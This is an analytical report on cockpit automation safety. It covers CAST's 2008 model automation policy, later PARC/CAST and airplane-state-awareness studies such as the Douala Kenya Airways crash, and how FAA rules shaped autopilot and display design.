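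Some of the success rates are almost meaningless because they rest on few or no incidents. The 50 percent rate for designating one pilot to take control comes from two incidents. "Point and acknowledge", in which both pilots point to a newly set clearance and confirm it, applied to none of the 50 incidents, but the team recorded its success rate as zero. The team put this practice in its model policy, although only one airline had it in its own policy. It may be a good habit, but the team had little reason to include it from either the incidents or common practice.

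The team also made arithmetic errors. For flying by hand when the flight path has to change immediately, it printed a success rate of 38 percent, which is actually the failure rate. The printed totals of 13 successes and 8 failures give a success rate of 62 percent. Some other totals differ by a few cases from the sum of the rows above them, but not by enough to change the general picture.

### Why "use the appropriate level" fails

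An instruction to choose the appropriate level of automation fails when a pilot is confused, which is when it matters most. A confused pilot does not know what the automation is doing and may not know which other level would work better. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team found that in nearly every case the crew either did not understand what the automation was doing or did not know how to use it to fix the error. Crews who then changed levels often made the problem worse.

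As an Airbus A320 climbed rapidly towards 5,000 feet, the pilot flying feared the autopilot would overshoot that altitude, so he disconnected it and levelled off by hand. He left the autothrottle on, and it stayed at climb power. The aircraft accelerated to 280 knots, 30 above the limit, before the crew disconnected the autothrottle too. The experts who reviewed the incident noted that Airbus recommends turning both systems off, regaining control and then turning them back on.

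On an A319, the co-pilot accidentally moved the thrust levers slightly out of position during the approach and put them back. The engines then began to accelerate, with no message explaining why. The captain tried to reset the speed mode with a knob on the panel, but it had no effect. He was about to pull the levers back, but first tried the autothrottle's own button, which reset it and gave him back control. By then the aircraft was flying at 300 knots or more.

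The experts thought the captain had tried to solve an automation problem with more automation. They suspected that his airline had a policy of always using the autothrottle, that this policy made its pilots reluctant to intervene, and that the pilots never saw the manufacturer's advice. The human factors director of the Air Line Pilots Association told Rosenkrans that, ideally, manufacturers' philosophies of automation shape the policies of the airlines that fly their aircraft.

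The team recommended that pilots base their first step on something they can see. If the aircraft is not at the height, track or speed they want, they should revert to a more direct level of automation and find out why later.

### What the model policy recommends

The model policy starts with the rule "fly the airplane". Pilots who are unsure of the modes or the energy state should not let the aircraft continue on an unstable or unpredictable path while they look for the cause. They should first step down to a level of automation they understand better, usually by selecting targets on the panel instead of using the flight management system. If that isn't enough, they should turn off the autopilot and autothrottle and fly by hand. Once the aircraft is back on its intended path and speed, they can start re-engaging the automation.

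This is the core of the first topic, philosophy. The team organised the rest of the policy under six more topics: levels of automation, situational awareness, communication, verification, monitoring, and workload. It asked airlines to compare their policies with all seven, fill any gaps, and reinforce the contents in procedures and training.

The team kept the principle that pilots should use the appropriate level of automation, and added practical guidance on choosing it. When a controller gives a brief change of altitude or heading, the pilot should set it on the panel, which keeps both pilots' heads up. A change that affects most of the remaining flight should go into the flight management system, which takes one pilot's attention for longer. The pilot flying keeps the authority to choose the level, and flying by hand may be the best choice.

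Under the policy, before engaging the autopilot, pilots should also check the modes and the flight director, a set of bars on the main display that show which way to steer. If the bars show that a large correction is needed, pilots should keep flying by hand until the bars are centred, because the autopilot might otherwise pitch or roll sharply.

For routine use, the team recommended that airlines adopt one of two short procedures already in use at some of them. CAMI is for the pilot flying:

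- **Confirm** inputs to the flight management system with the other pilot.
- **Activate** them.
- **Monitor** the mode annunciator to make sure the system does what it should.
- **Intervene** if it does not.

VVM (verbalise, verify and monitor) is a procedure for both pilots. The team wrote that such procedures are easy to train and have been shown to help crews, but it cited no study.

CAMI might not have kept the Airbus crew from losing their altitude restriction, because they were making the inputs together and the mode annunciator looked normal. The section on verification would have helped more. There, the team asks pilots to know which mode and target the aircraft is following now, whether it is responding as intended, and which mode and target come next. To know the next target, the crew would have had to look for the 13,000-foot restriction.

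The team did not assume that less automation is always safer. If the autopilot disconnects by itself, the team advises pilots to engage the second autopilot at once to reduce their workload. In one of its incidents, the co-pilot of a Boeing 747 was flying by hand when he pulled the nose up to clear a cloud, and the aircraft overshot its assigned altitude by 300 feet. The experts listed using the autopilot as one way to have prevented this.

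Pilots also need to practise flying by hand. A Boeing 767 captain who was too high on an approach turned off both the autopilot and the autothrottle, as he had always done on an older aircraft. He then forgot to add power, and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off at 3,000 feet. In two years on the 767, he had come to depend on the autothrottle more than he realised. The model policy encourages manual flying when conditions permit, to keep pilots proficient. Seven of the 17 airlines already had this in their policies.

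The team presented its guidance as examples for airlines to adapt, and said other responses might be equally appropriate. It used Airbus and Boeing terms because the two companies had built about 80 percent of the airliners in service in 2008.

### How much the incidents can prove

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, cited the findings in its *Flight Deck Automation Policy* (2010). Singapore's regulator, CAAS, repeated the statement that in all 50 cases pilots could not return the aircraft to its intended path in good time. That statement is too strong. In one case, a Boeing 777 levelled off 150 feet above its assigned altitude and began to slow down. The crew noticed, disconnected the autopilot and flew down to the right altitude without breaking any rule. The experts wrote that the crew in another case had caught the error.

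A more basic problem is that the team studied only flights on which something had gone wrong. By the team's standard, only 11 percent of the crews for whom mode awareness was relevant had maintained it. To find out whether poor mode awareness contributed to the incidents, the team would have needed the same figure for ordinary flights. If that figure were also 11 percent, poor mode awareness would not explain why these flights went wrong and others did not. The raters also knew how each flight had turned out, which made it easy to see a missed check as a failure.

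The reports are a skewed sample even of flights that went wrong. Pilots choose whether to file, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid an FAA penalty. This gives them much more reason to report a missed altitude than a minute of confusion that nobody else noticed. Pilots who never realised they had misunderstood a mode could not report it.

The study also leaves no way to tell whether the crews in the 50 incidents worked for airlines with 25 of the practices or with two, because the team removed the airlines' names from the table of policies and the published ASRS reports do not identify the airline. A crew may have scored "no" on a practice that its airline had never asked for. The gap analysis therefore cannot show that airlines with fuller policies had fewer incidents, which would have been the best argument for a model policy.

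The reports are valuable for showing how confusion develops. In one of the older incidents, a crew climbed towards 41,000 feet in vertical speed mode, in which the autopilot holds a set rate of climb even if the aircraft has to slow down to keep it. At 39,900 feet they noticed that their speed had fallen to 210 knots, and they descended to regain it. They wrote that vertical speed mode could lead to a stall at high altitude. Later, in October 2004, a Pinnacle Airlines jet crashed at Jefferson City, Missouri, after its crew used the same mode to reach 41,000 feet. According to Sumwalt (2008), in *Flight Deck Automation Working Group*, the National Transportation Safety Board called this a misuse of automation that left the aircraft with critically low energy.

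### Incidents that a policy would not have prevented

The team published expert reviews of 23 of the 50 incidents, most of which end with a question about whether a change of policy or procedure could address the problem. In about half of the 23, the experts suggested something that might help. In five they answered "none", and in most of the others they left the question blank or gave no clear answer.

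The strongest example in favour of a better policy is a Boeing 737 flight on which the co-pilot changed the arrival route in the computer without telling the captain, who had no training in that navigation system. The experts blamed the airline's weak automation policy, among other things, and recommended that pilots verbalise, verify and monitor. But in one of the five "none" cases, they noted that Boeing's manual already covered the point, so that crew needed to follow the existing guidance more than it needed a new policy.

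The team or its experts listed software or design as a known or possible factor in at least nine of the 50 incidents. On one takeoff, a Boeing 777 captain switched on the autopilot by mistake while trying to turn on the autothrottle. When the co-pilot pulled back to lift off, the controls did not move. People were working at the far end of the runway, and he had to pull much harder before the autopilot disconnected. The experts thought a policy could address this but might not be the best solution. They suggested, among other things, making it impossible to engage the autopilot on the ground.

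Two Boeing 737 crews each set a lower altitude for a later descent, switched off the vertical navigation mode and selected a higher speed, expecting to stay level. Instead, the autopilot changed to a mode that does not hold altitude, and both aircraft climbed as the engines sped up. No altitude warning sounded, because the pilots had already set the new altitude. One aircraft came within 1,000 feet vertically of another airliner, or 500 feet by the other crew's estimate. The second crew's co-pilot repeated the steps the next day in a different aircraft and got the same result.

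The experts listed this mode's design as a contributing factor in both cases, but noted that the system had worked as designed. They recommended more training and better guidance on changing modes. This is unsurprising given the team's assignment, but crews would still have to remember their training.

In September 2008, a month after the SE-30 report came out, Robert Sumwalt of the National Transportation Safety Board told the wider working group that the best way to deal with a hazard is to remove it by design. He ranked guarding people against it second and warning them of it third. Procedures and training, which include the model policy, came last.

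## What did the team find when it studied automation again after 2008?

Pilots were still losing track of their automation. The wider working group on cockpit automation, which CAST set up with an FAA rulemaking committee (PARC), reported in September 2013. Between 2010 and 2013, two new CAST teams also studied 18 flights on which crews lost awareness of their aircraft's attitude or energy state. Most of the evidence in both studies predates August 2008, when CAST published its model automation policy, so it is weak evidence of whether that policy worked and better evidence about the training and procedures that pilots already had.

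### A study that included ordinary flights

The working group began in 2006 and expected to finish in 2009, according to *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), but it took four years longer. Its 34 members included people from the FAA, Airbus, Boeing, several airlines and the Air Line Pilots Association, as well as academic researchers. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) lists 28 findings and 18 recommendations, though its covering letter and the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2014) both give the number of findings as 29.

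The group had far more data than the SE-30 review team, which had analysed 50 pilot reports in detail.

| Source | Coverage | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential pilot reports, 2001 to 2007 | United States | 734 |
| Accident reports | Worldwide | 26 |
| Major incident reports | Worldwide | 20 |
| Observed normal flights | Worldwide | 9,155 |
| Observers' written accounts | Worldwide | More than 2,200 |
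| Interviews | Worldwide | 11 operators, 6 manufacturers, 1 training organisation |

The observed flights were the most important addition, because the SE-30 team had looked only at flights where something had gone wrong. The observations came from line operations safety audits, in which trained observers ride in the cockpit and record the hazards crews meet and the errors they make. The working group received the results as totals. The written accounts covered only flights where the observer had rated the crew's use of automation poor, marginal or outstanding, so they are less useful for judging an average crew.

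On ordinary flights, crews often did not fully check their entries in the flight management system, and this rarely affected the flight path. Observers sometimes rated a crew highly just for completing the required checks. Many of the crews in the SE-30 incidents had also skipped checks, but it now seems that many crews skip them and land safely.

The working group thought the checks had some value, and compared them to seat belts, which make no difference on most journeys. But the computers are so reliable that a busy pilot sees little benefit in checking them, and the group doubted that stricter procedures would solve this.

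It also found that incidents are an uncertain guide to accidents. Crews dealt with an equipment malfunction on 20 percent of normal flights. Malfunctions were a factor in more than half of the major incidents but only 15 percent of the accidents. The group explained that the pilots in the major incidents had coped. Looking only at incidents, as the SE-30 team had, would therefore lead to an overestimate of how often malfunctions cause crashes.

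### Mode errors, manual flying and reliance

Mode selection errors played a part in 27 percent of the accidents, or about seven of the 26. More than 60 percent involved manual flying errors, such as responding wrongly to an upset or letting the speed fall. In about a quarter, the pilots were overconfident in the automation. In more than half, they had become so detached from the flying that they were not ready to take over.

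These categories overlap, and they depend on what each investigator chose to write about. The percentages also do not apply to airline accidents in general, because the group selected accidents that involved control of the flight path.

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group thought that heavy use of automation and poor manual flying could reinforce each other. Some airlines tell pilots to use the automation whenever possible, because it is more precise and reduces workload. Their pilots then practice flying by hand less and lose confidence in their skills, which makes them more reluctant to take over when the automation goes wrong.

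Almost every group of interviewees mentioned a possible decline in pilots' manual flying skills, but few had direct evidence, because airlines do not usually measure these skills. Trainers said the manual exercises in recurrent training were so familiar and repetitive that they might not reveal a pilot's underlying ability. The working group cited a 1995 study that found differences in control inputs between pilots of more and less automated aircraft, especially in abnormal situations. That study compared the two groups at a single point in time, so it could not show whether skills had declined.

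Pilots rarely fly go-arounds and often find them difficult. On the audited flights, crews abandoned only 3 percent of unstable approaches, and in 98 percent of those go-arounds they exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Most crews who continued an unstable approach landed within all limits.

Poor use of modes contributed to more than 40 percent of the poor or marginal ratings, both in takeoff and climb and in descent and landing. The observers' written accounts showed that crews who correctly called out and cross-checked their modes could still become confused. In vertical speed mode, for example, a pilot can call out the mode correctly and still not expect the aircraft to slow down as it climbs. The crews who avoided confusion knew more than the procedures required and briefed each other on what the automation would do next.

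Sometimes even an attentive pilot would have trouble knowing what to expect. One airline told the group about a flight management system that could not handle a simple instruction during cruise to reach a certain altitude by a certain waypoint. Pilots could enter the restriction in the usual way and it looked correct at a glance, but the system then gave the wrong guidance.

### From an automation policy to a flight path policy

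The working group said that airlines should build on the SE-30 team's work, but it revised several parts of the 2008 model policy.

| Topic | Model policy, 2008 | Working group, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Managing the automation | Managing the flight path, with automation as one tool |
| Choice of automation | The appropriate level | A suitable combination of systems, without rigid levels |
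| When pilots are confused | Step down a level, then fly by hand if necessary | No single answer for every aircraft and situation |
| Manual flying | Encourage it when conditions permit | Identify suitable opportunities in the policy |

The subject changed because several airlines told the group that they had put too much emphasis on mode awareness and not enough on where the aircraft was going. A pilot who is busy announcing modes can lose track of the flight path. The SE-30 team had shared this concern, since its policy began with "fly the airplane", but most of its detailed guidance was about operating the automation.

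The bigger change was that several airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose a combination of automated systems that suits the situation. These airlines had previously defined a series of automation levels, from everything off to everything on, and required pilots to work with them. After trying this in training and on regular flights, they concluded that the combinations can't be ranked in a single order. A pilot can use the autothrottle without the autopilot, or follow the flight director by hand while the flight management system supplies the route, and neither is clearly the higher level.

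The group still saw some value in pilots using levels to talk about automation. It also wanted policies to separate guidance (where the targets come from) from control (whether the pilot or the autopilot is following them). This distinction describes the possible combinations better than a single scale does.

A confused pilot will find it no easier to choose a suitable combination of automated systems than an appropriate level of automation. The working group warned that turning everything off may be too simple, and gave the example of disconnecting the autopilot but leaving the automatic thrust on. The A320 pilot in the SE-30 incidents who did this exceeded his speed limit. The best response probably does vary between aircraft, as the group said, but pilots need to learn the right one for theirs before they become confused.

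The team found no single policy that would suit every airline. Even airlines that flew the same aircraft type had very different policies, partly because of their history and the kind of flying they did.

### Eighteen flights that got away from their crews

CAST chartered a team in August 2010 to analyze airplane state awareness. Crews' loss of this awareness was a large part of the loss-of-control problem. In a Boeing presentation of the study, *Loss of Control Due to Flight Crew Loss of Airplane State Awareness*, Andjorin (2015) attributed 1,270 deaths between 2003 and 2012 to 13 jet accidents in which this happened.

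The team first listed 30 accidents and incidents from 1998 to 2010. It looked for the best examples of events caused partly by the crew's loss of awareness, according to Rosenkrans (2015), in *Airplane State Awareness*. It then analysed 13 of the accidents and five of the incidents in detail, using the official investigation reports. In half of these 18 events the crew lost awareness of the aircraft's attitude, and in the other half they lost awareness of its energy state.

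The team found 12 recurring themes, and at least six of them were present in every event.

| Theme | Events out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Distraction | 18 |
| Ineffective alerts | 18 |
| No outside view, because of darkness or cloud | 17 |
| Poor crew resource management | 16 |
| Automation confusion | 14 |
| Weak safety culture | 12 |
| Control inputs that made things worse | 12 |
| Training problems | 9 |
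| Impaired crew, nearly always from fatigue | 7 |
| Poor knowledge of aircraft systems | 7 |
| Maintenance problems | 6 |
| Invalid data from sensors | 5 |

Like the SE-30 scores, these totals lack comparison figures from ordinary flights, so they do not show how dangerous each theme is. The team also chose the events because the crews had lost awareness, so themes connected with awareness were bound to be common.

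Automation confusion covered several kinds of mistake. *Factors that Influenced Airplane State Awareness Accidents and Incidents* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2019), a NASA follow-up to the CAST study, describes some of them. On a Provincial Airlines turboprop, the crew lost speed while climbing in vertical speed mode. On a Thomsonfly Boeing 737, the pilot did not know that the autothrottle had failed. On a Turkish Airlines 737, a faulty altitude sensor triggered a mode that held the engines at idle during the approach.

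In six of the events, including these three, the autopilot made matters worse as the aircraft slowed. It kept raising the nose to hold its altitude or flight path until the aircraft was close to a stall.

### An autopilot that was never on

Shortly after midnight on 5 May 2007, a Kenya Airways Boeing 737-800 crashed after taking off from Douala, Cameroon, killing all 114 people on board. Andjorin described the sequence of events as the CAST team understood it.

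The captain, who was flying, had 8,682 hours of experience. The co-pilot had 831 and had not yet received training in crew resource management. Heavy rain had delayed their departure, and both were concentrating on finding a way around the storms.

The aircraft tended to roll gently to the right, and at first the captain kept it level with small movements of the control wheel. At about 1,000 feet he stopped making them. Thirteen seconds later he said "OK, command", referring to the autopilot's normal setting, but the autopilot was not engaged. The co-pilot did not reply. The aircraft had already banked 11 degrees to the right. For another 40 seconds, the pilots tried to steer around the weather with the heading selector, which had no effect without the autopilot.

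The roll was too slow for the pilots to feel, and in the dark they could detect it only from their instruments. The team inferred from the forces on the aircraft that the turn was unintentional. A pilot who banks on purpose and wants to hold altitude has to pull back on the controls, which presses everyone into their seats, and this crew had not pulled back.

As the bank approached 35 degrees, an automatic voice called out "bank angle". The captain turned the wheel right, left and right again, but mostly right, which steepened the bank. The crew then engaged the autopilot. Because the captain was still pushing on the wheel, the autopilot switched to a mode that follows the pilot's inputs and did not level the wings. The co-pilot told the captain to go right, then corrected himself to left. By the end, the two pilots were turning their controls in opposite directions, and the bank reached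 115 degrees.

The cross-check in the 2008 model policy could have caught the mistake at the start. If the co-pilot had looked at the mode annunciator when the captain said "command", he should have seen that the autopilot was off. The policy's advice to use less automation when confused would probably have helped less, because neither pilot seems to have realised anything was wrong until the alert sounded. Before then, their only clue was that the heading selector had no effect.

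The aircraft also gave the crew no clear warning that the autopilot had failed to engage. According to Mumaw and colleagues, 737s now have one.

### What CAST asked airlines to change

The implementation team worked from March 2012 to June 2013 and proposed 11 safety enhancements, numbered SE-192 to SE-202. Seven dealt with training and procedures, and four with aircraft alerts, displays and protections. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) also planned feasibility studies and research. CAST described the seven training and procedure enhancements as follows:

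| Enhancement | What airlines should do | Evidence from the 18 events |
|---|---|---|
| SE-193 | Assess the risks of test, ferry and demonstration flights | One accident on a test flight |
| SE-194 | Update procedures, find out why pilots ignore some, and explain the reasons for them | Poor adherence in 15 events |
| SE-195 | Check the quality of training, especially from outside companies | Several crews did not respond as they had been trained to |
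| SE-196 | Practise realistic upsets and approaches to a stall | Many crews responded wrongly |
| SE-197 | Make controlling the aircraft the first priority when something goes wrong | Many crews put something else first |
| SE-198 | Practise go-arounds in realistic scenarios | Some events involved go-arounds |
| SE-199 | Train pilots in the separate roles of flying and monitoring | Many crews worked together poorly |

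SE-197 repeats the model policy's central advice and extends it to any abnormal situation. SE-198 covers a manoeuvre that the working group had also found crews flying badly. Under SE-194, airlines should investigate why pilots skip procedures before telling them to try harder, which fits what the observers had seen on ordinary flights.

The team predicted that the 11 enhancements together would cut the risk of this kind of accident in the United States by about 70 percent by 2018 and 80 percent by 2025. These were expert estimates that assumed everyone would carry out the plan.

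None of the seven is mainly about automation, although automation confusion was present in 14 of the events. A chart in Andjorin's presentation seems to show that the 11 enhancements did not address the confusion in nine of those 14, and that CAST left those cases to research. If so, the team expected more training in crew coordination or stall recovery to help crews notice the consequences of automation confusion sooner and recover, but not to prevent most of it.

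### How one pilot should challenge the other

Pilots often swap the flying and monitoring roles between flights, so the monitoring pilot may be a captain or a co-pilot. SE-199 is meant to turn monitoring from a general duty into a skill that airlines teach and test.

There were good reasons for this in the 18 events. On a West Caribbean MD-82 that lost speed at high altitude in 2005, the captain thought the engines had failed and pulled the nose up. The co-pilot told him that the aircraft had stalled, but did not take the controls during the fall, which lasted at least three minutes. All 160 people on board died. On an Icelandair Boeing 757 near Oslo in 2002, the captain was pitching down towards the ground despite a loud terrain warning when the co-pilot grabbed the controls and saved the aircraft.

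Under the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Enhanced Crew Resource Management (CRM) Training* (2022), the current version of the plan, the monitoring pilot should intervene in stages:

1. Point out the problem, for example by asking about the falling speed.
2. Suggest a specific action, and insist on it if necessary.
3. Take control if that is the only way to prevent an accident.

Airlines should practise this in simulator scenarios where the flying pilot loses track of attitude or energy state. CAST modelled these on existing exercises in which one pilot becomes incapacitated. Co-pilots also need to know that they can challenge a captain, because the captain's authority can make them hesitate.

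Taking control can create a new danger. On another Icelandair 757, near Baltimore, both pilots were moving the controls without realising they were working against each other. SE-199 therefore includes training in how to hand over control clearly.

SE-199 works best when one pilot understands the situation and the other doesn't. At Douala, both pilots apparently believed the autopilot was on, so the co-pilot had no reason to challenge the captain until the last few seconds. Better monitoring might have revealed the mistake, but the stages of intervention only begin once somebody has noticed it.

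CAST adopted SE-199 in August 2013 and wanted every airline pilot to have the revised training by the end of 2018, a deadline it later extended to August 2019. In its plan, CAST estimated the total cost at $11.4 million, mostly for staff at 55 airlines to rewrite their courses. It assumed that the new material would not lengthen anyone's training, so airlines would have to change or cut something else to fit it in.

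In 2013, the working group cited a Boeing survey of pilots around the world. In that survey, 99 percent of pilots thought monitoring and cross-checking were important, but only 47 percent said their recurrent training explicitly covered how to detect and manage errors.

### Why did the same problem come back?

The data in both studies are too early to show whether the 2008 model policy failed. The working group's pilot reports end in 2007, and the group used only accidents and major incidents with final reports available by July 2009. Of the 18 events in the other study, 13 happened before the policy came out. The other five happened in the seven months after, when many airlines had probably not yet changed their manuals or retrained their pilots.

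The two studies are a better test of earlier advice. Rosenkrans reported in 2008 that the airlines' trade association had already urged pilots in 1998 to scan the mode annunciator deliberately, not just to confirm their own selections. Mode confusion persisted after ten years of such advice.

Another possible explanation is that CAST was looking at different airlines. Rosenkrans counted 14 of the 18 events as foreign and four as American, but one of those four was the Icelandair flight near Baltimore. US airlines (Midwest Express, Colgan Air and Empire Air) therefore operated only three of the 18 flights. CAST wrote its enhancements for US airlines, so the other 15 flights are little evidence of whether US airlines had followed them.

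The three US flights are not clear cases of mode confusion either. According to Mumaw and colleagues, the Midwest Express crew had false airspeed readings, the Empire pilot controlled his speed badly while flying by hand, and the Colgan pilot mismanaged the thrust. This fits the idea that US airlines had less trouble with modes than other airlines did, but three flights are too few to establish it.

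The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that mode confusion came up consistently in the combined reports that US pilots filed with their own airlines, so the problem was not limited to foreign carriers. Foreign operators could also use CAST's advice. A model circular for the Asia-Pacific region offers airlines a sample automation policy and cites CAST's 2008 report. In November 2022, a safety group for the Americas was still issuing a sample policy with the same title as that report.

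The effect of weak adoption is harder to judge because the working group did not compare mode errors at airlines with different policies. By 2013, more airlines had written automation policies, but some let pilots use whatever level of automation they considered appropriate, while others required the highest level possible. The group also found that pilots often skipped checks their airlines already required, so pilots may not follow a policy even after their airline adopts it.

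The best-supported explanation is that the remedy was limited. Calling out and checking modes works only if pilots notice and understand the mode display. Boeing researchers had reported in 2004 that pilots missed 30 to 40 percent of changes on the mode annunciator, although a green box highlighted each change. Some crews became confused even when they called out and checked their modes correctly. These checks probably still prevent some errors, but the working group had no way to count how much confusion the checks had prevented.

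The group therefore recommended better training and procedures for the near term. It recommended fewer and simpler modes only for the longer term, because airlines replace their aircraft slowly.

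## Could a voluntary partnership change flight deck design?

CAST had some influence on the design of new aircraft, mainly by backing regulations and guidance that FAA advisory committees were already writing. It had less success with aircraft already in service. When it asked manufacturers about adding new alerts and displays to out-of-production types, they reported that none of the features was feasible.

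### What CAST wanted from new designs in 2003

Two enhancements from the first loss-of-control study dealt with autoflight systems and displays. Under SE-32, the Loss of Control Joint Safety Implementation Team wanted the autopilots and autothrottles on new types to:

- give way when a pilot pushes or pulls hard on the controls;
- warn the crew if the aircraft departs significantly from its autopilot targets;
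- protect against low speed;
- make it unlikely that uneven thrust will cause a loss of control;
- stay engaged while they are correctly bringing the aircraft back to its targets.

An autopilot that gave way might have saved the Airbus at Nagoya, where the crew pushed against one that kept raising the nose.

SE-34 listed eleven display and alerting features, including a speed trend indicator, pitch and bank limits, and a warning when the instruments disagree about speed, altitude or attitude. The team also wanted mode changes to stand out, for example by blinking, changing colour or appearing in a box. A box may not be enough, since pilots in Boeing's 2004 research often missed boxed mode changes.

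### The planned outputs were documents

No manufacturer promised in either plan to build anything. SE-32's output was an amended FAA regulation on autopilots, with a matching advisory circular and European equivalents. SE-34's output was a revised, nonbinding circular on cockpit displays. The Loss of Control Joint Safety Implementation Team listed the risk that manufacturers might be unwilling to follow it. The team also worried that a list of recommended features in the circular could limit manufacturers' freedom to design a coherent cockpit.

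CAST sometimes asked manufacturers for commitments. For SE-85, which covers displays that show the flight path from the side, the manufacturers' trade association approached Airbus, Boeing, Embraer and Bombardier. All four agreed to fit the displays in future designs, according to SKYbrary's *SE085*.

For SE-32 and SE-34, CAST relied on the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, through which industry experts help the FAA draft rules. The autopilot work was well under way before CAST became involved. The FAA's *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Transport Airplane and Engine Issues* (1997) gave a new working group 18 months to update the regulation. The group needed more than four years, and the committee sent its recommendations to the FAA in April 2002. CAST's plan, dated February 2003, still allowed 180 days for this step.

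CAST may have influenced the recommendations before then, because its design team had coordinated with the working group. But the FAA had assigned the group's task in response to accident investigators' recommendations and its own 1996 study of cockpit automation, so the agency would probably have changed the rule even without CAST.

The plan gave regulators four years from receiving the recommendations. The FAA published the final rule, *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), in the Federal Register on 11 April 2006, just within that period. Its circular, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), followed in July, less than three months after the deadline. EASA, Europe's regulator, proposed its matching change the same year in *Flight Guidance Systems* (2006).

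CAST's influence is clearer for SE-34. The SE-34 plan called for the FAA to give the display circular higher priority and add CAST's features to the committee's task. According to minutes published by the FAA, the committee's report included a response to SE-34. The FAA issued the revised circular in June 2007, a few months past the planned four years.

### What the autopilot rule requires

Under the 2006 rule, an autopilot may not create a potential hazard when a pilot overrides it. The French manufacturer Dassault objected to the FAA treating an override as a normal event. It supported more protection where feasible, but argued that pilots were primarily responsible for operating the system properly and needed adequate knowledge and procedures. The FAA replied that pilots did not always follow their training, and that the aircraft had to remain safe when they did not. This is a good argument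 for changing the design, because a confused or frightened pilot may push on the controls without first disconnecting the autopilot.

The requirement for low-speed protection is weaker than it sounds, because an alert that prompts the pilot to act is enough to meet it. The FAA's proposed wording seemed to require the system itself to prevent unsafe speeds, but the agency clarified it after Dassault pointed this out.

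Manufacturers had also tried to limit the cost. In April 2002, three trade associations asked the FAA to state that the rule did not require additional systems, such as angle-of-attack sensors. They said the working group had already agreed on this. Robert Robeson of the Aerospace Industries Association, whom CAST's team named as project lead for both SE-32 and SE-34, signed the request. His involvement gave CAST a direct link to the rulemaking, but he also represented the companies that would have to comply.

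Other parts of the rule match CAST's aims more closely. Manufacturers must design the controls and displays to minimise confusion about what the system is doing. They must show the current mode, any armed modes and any automatic changes, and may not rely on a switch's position to show them. The rule does not specifically require a warning when the aircraft departs from its autopilot targets, but it forbids the system from creating hazardous deviations.

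The rule probably changed little on large airliners. According to the Federal Register, the types then in production already met its key provisions voluntarily, so the FAA attributed the safety benefits only to business jets. It estimated the cost at $116.5 million. At the agency's standard discount rate, the rule would have to prevent about seven crashes over 34 years to pay for itself. The FAA found no closely matching business jet accidents in a recent 20-year period, but it found four incidents that it thought could have become accidents.

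This makes it hard to credit SE-32 with the improvement in new airliners, though the rule is still useful to airlines because it prevents future designs from falling below the standard. It is also hard to credit SE-34, because its own plan says that the latest cockpits already addressed most of the display issues. The FAA adopted another rule in 2013 to reduce crew errors caused by poor design, and *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* said that rule would not affect current industry design practices either.

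### Why a new design takes decades to matter

New design rules leave most aircraft unchanged for a long time. The 2006 rule applies to new types and to some significant changes to existing ones. A manufacturer making a significant change can avoid a requirement by showing that compliance would be impractical. It can also keep building an approved design for years, and its customers can keep flying those aircraft for decades.

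Suppose airlines replace 4 percent of their fleet each year, based on the 25-year working life the FAA assumed in its analysis of the rule. If the first aircraft designed to the rule had entered service in 2012, airlines would have replaced 32 percent of the fleet by 2020. But if half of those deliveries were older designs still in production, only 16 percent of the fleet would have had the new features. This is consistent with the low 2020 scores CAST's team gave SE-32 and SE-34.

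Accident investigators had wanted a faster remedy for some of these problems. After an American Airlines MD-80 struck trees in 1995, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended an audible warning for excessive bank or pitch on both new and existing airliners with autopilots. The working group considered the recommendation, but the regulation it proposed would not affect aircraft the FAA had already approved.

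A design can be too far along to change years before it carries passengers. Boeing was still developing the 737 MAX when CAST set up its later study of existing types at the end of 2013, but CAST treated it as an existing design because Boeing had already frozen its configuration and settled the basis for its certification. A 737 MAX delivered in 2026 could still be flying in 2051.

### A clear day on the cockpit display

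CAST returned to cockpit design after studying the 18 flights on which crews lost awareness of attitude or energy state. It eventually adopted 19 enhancements from that work, including seven on design. Manufacturers had shown the study team their latest technologies. An FAA co-chair of the study told Rosenkrans that the most promising ones could in theory have eliminated 60 percent of the awareness problems in those events. Much of the technology therefore already existed, and the difficulty was getting it into aircraft.

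| Enhancement | Aircraft covered | Feature | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-192 | Existing aircraft | Low-speed alert | First part closed in 2015; second part due December 2023 |
| SE-200 | New programmes | Virtual daytime view | Closed in 2021 |
| SE-201 | New programmes | Bank alert with recovery guidance | Closed in 2019 |
| SE-202 | New fly-by-wire programmes | Bank-angle protection | Manufacturers' replies reported in 2014 |
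| SE-204 | Current types without fly-by-wire | Feasibility studies | Closed in 2018 |
| SE-205 | Out-of-production types | Feasibility studies | Closed in 2018 |

SE-200 covers what CAST called virtual day-VMC displays. Visual meteorological conditions (VMC) are weather clear enough to fly by looking outside. The display gives pilots an artificial view of the ground and horizon at night or in cloud, conditions present in 17 of the 18 events. According to the SE-200 plan, CAST's *Design* (2021), both pilots should always have the display in front of them, and it should also show where the aircraft is heading, whether it is speeding up or slowing down, and how far its speed is from the intended speed.

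CAST estimated that each manufacturer would spend $6 million to $15 million developing the display for its first aircraft, and less on later ones. NASA first had to study questions such as how wide the view should be and whether it still helped over water, where there are few visual cues. The research finished almost two years late. The FAA's guidance was due in June 2018 but wasn't complete until May 2021.

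CAST had already closed the manufacturers' part of SE-200 in August 2020, after Airbus and Boeing reported programmes to install the displays in new types, and in older ones "as feasible". Their reports are evidence of a plan, but they do not show how many aircraft have the display.

Bank-angle guidance is simpler and cheaper. On recent systems, a voice calls out "bank angle" at 35 degrees. At 45 degrees, it tells the pilot which way to roll, and a red arrow on the main display points in the same direction. This could have helped at Douala, where the captain steered mostly the wrong way and the co-pilot at first gave him the wrong direction.

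Under SE-201, CAST wanted this guidance applied to programmes launched after 1 January 2015, at an estimated cost of $1 million to $5 million for the first programme. According to the enhancement's plan, *Design* (2019), CAST closed the work a year early because manufacturers had already met the enhancement's intent on new types. Neither Airbus nor Boeing launched an all-new airliner between 2015 and 2020, so the enhancement had little chance to change what they built.

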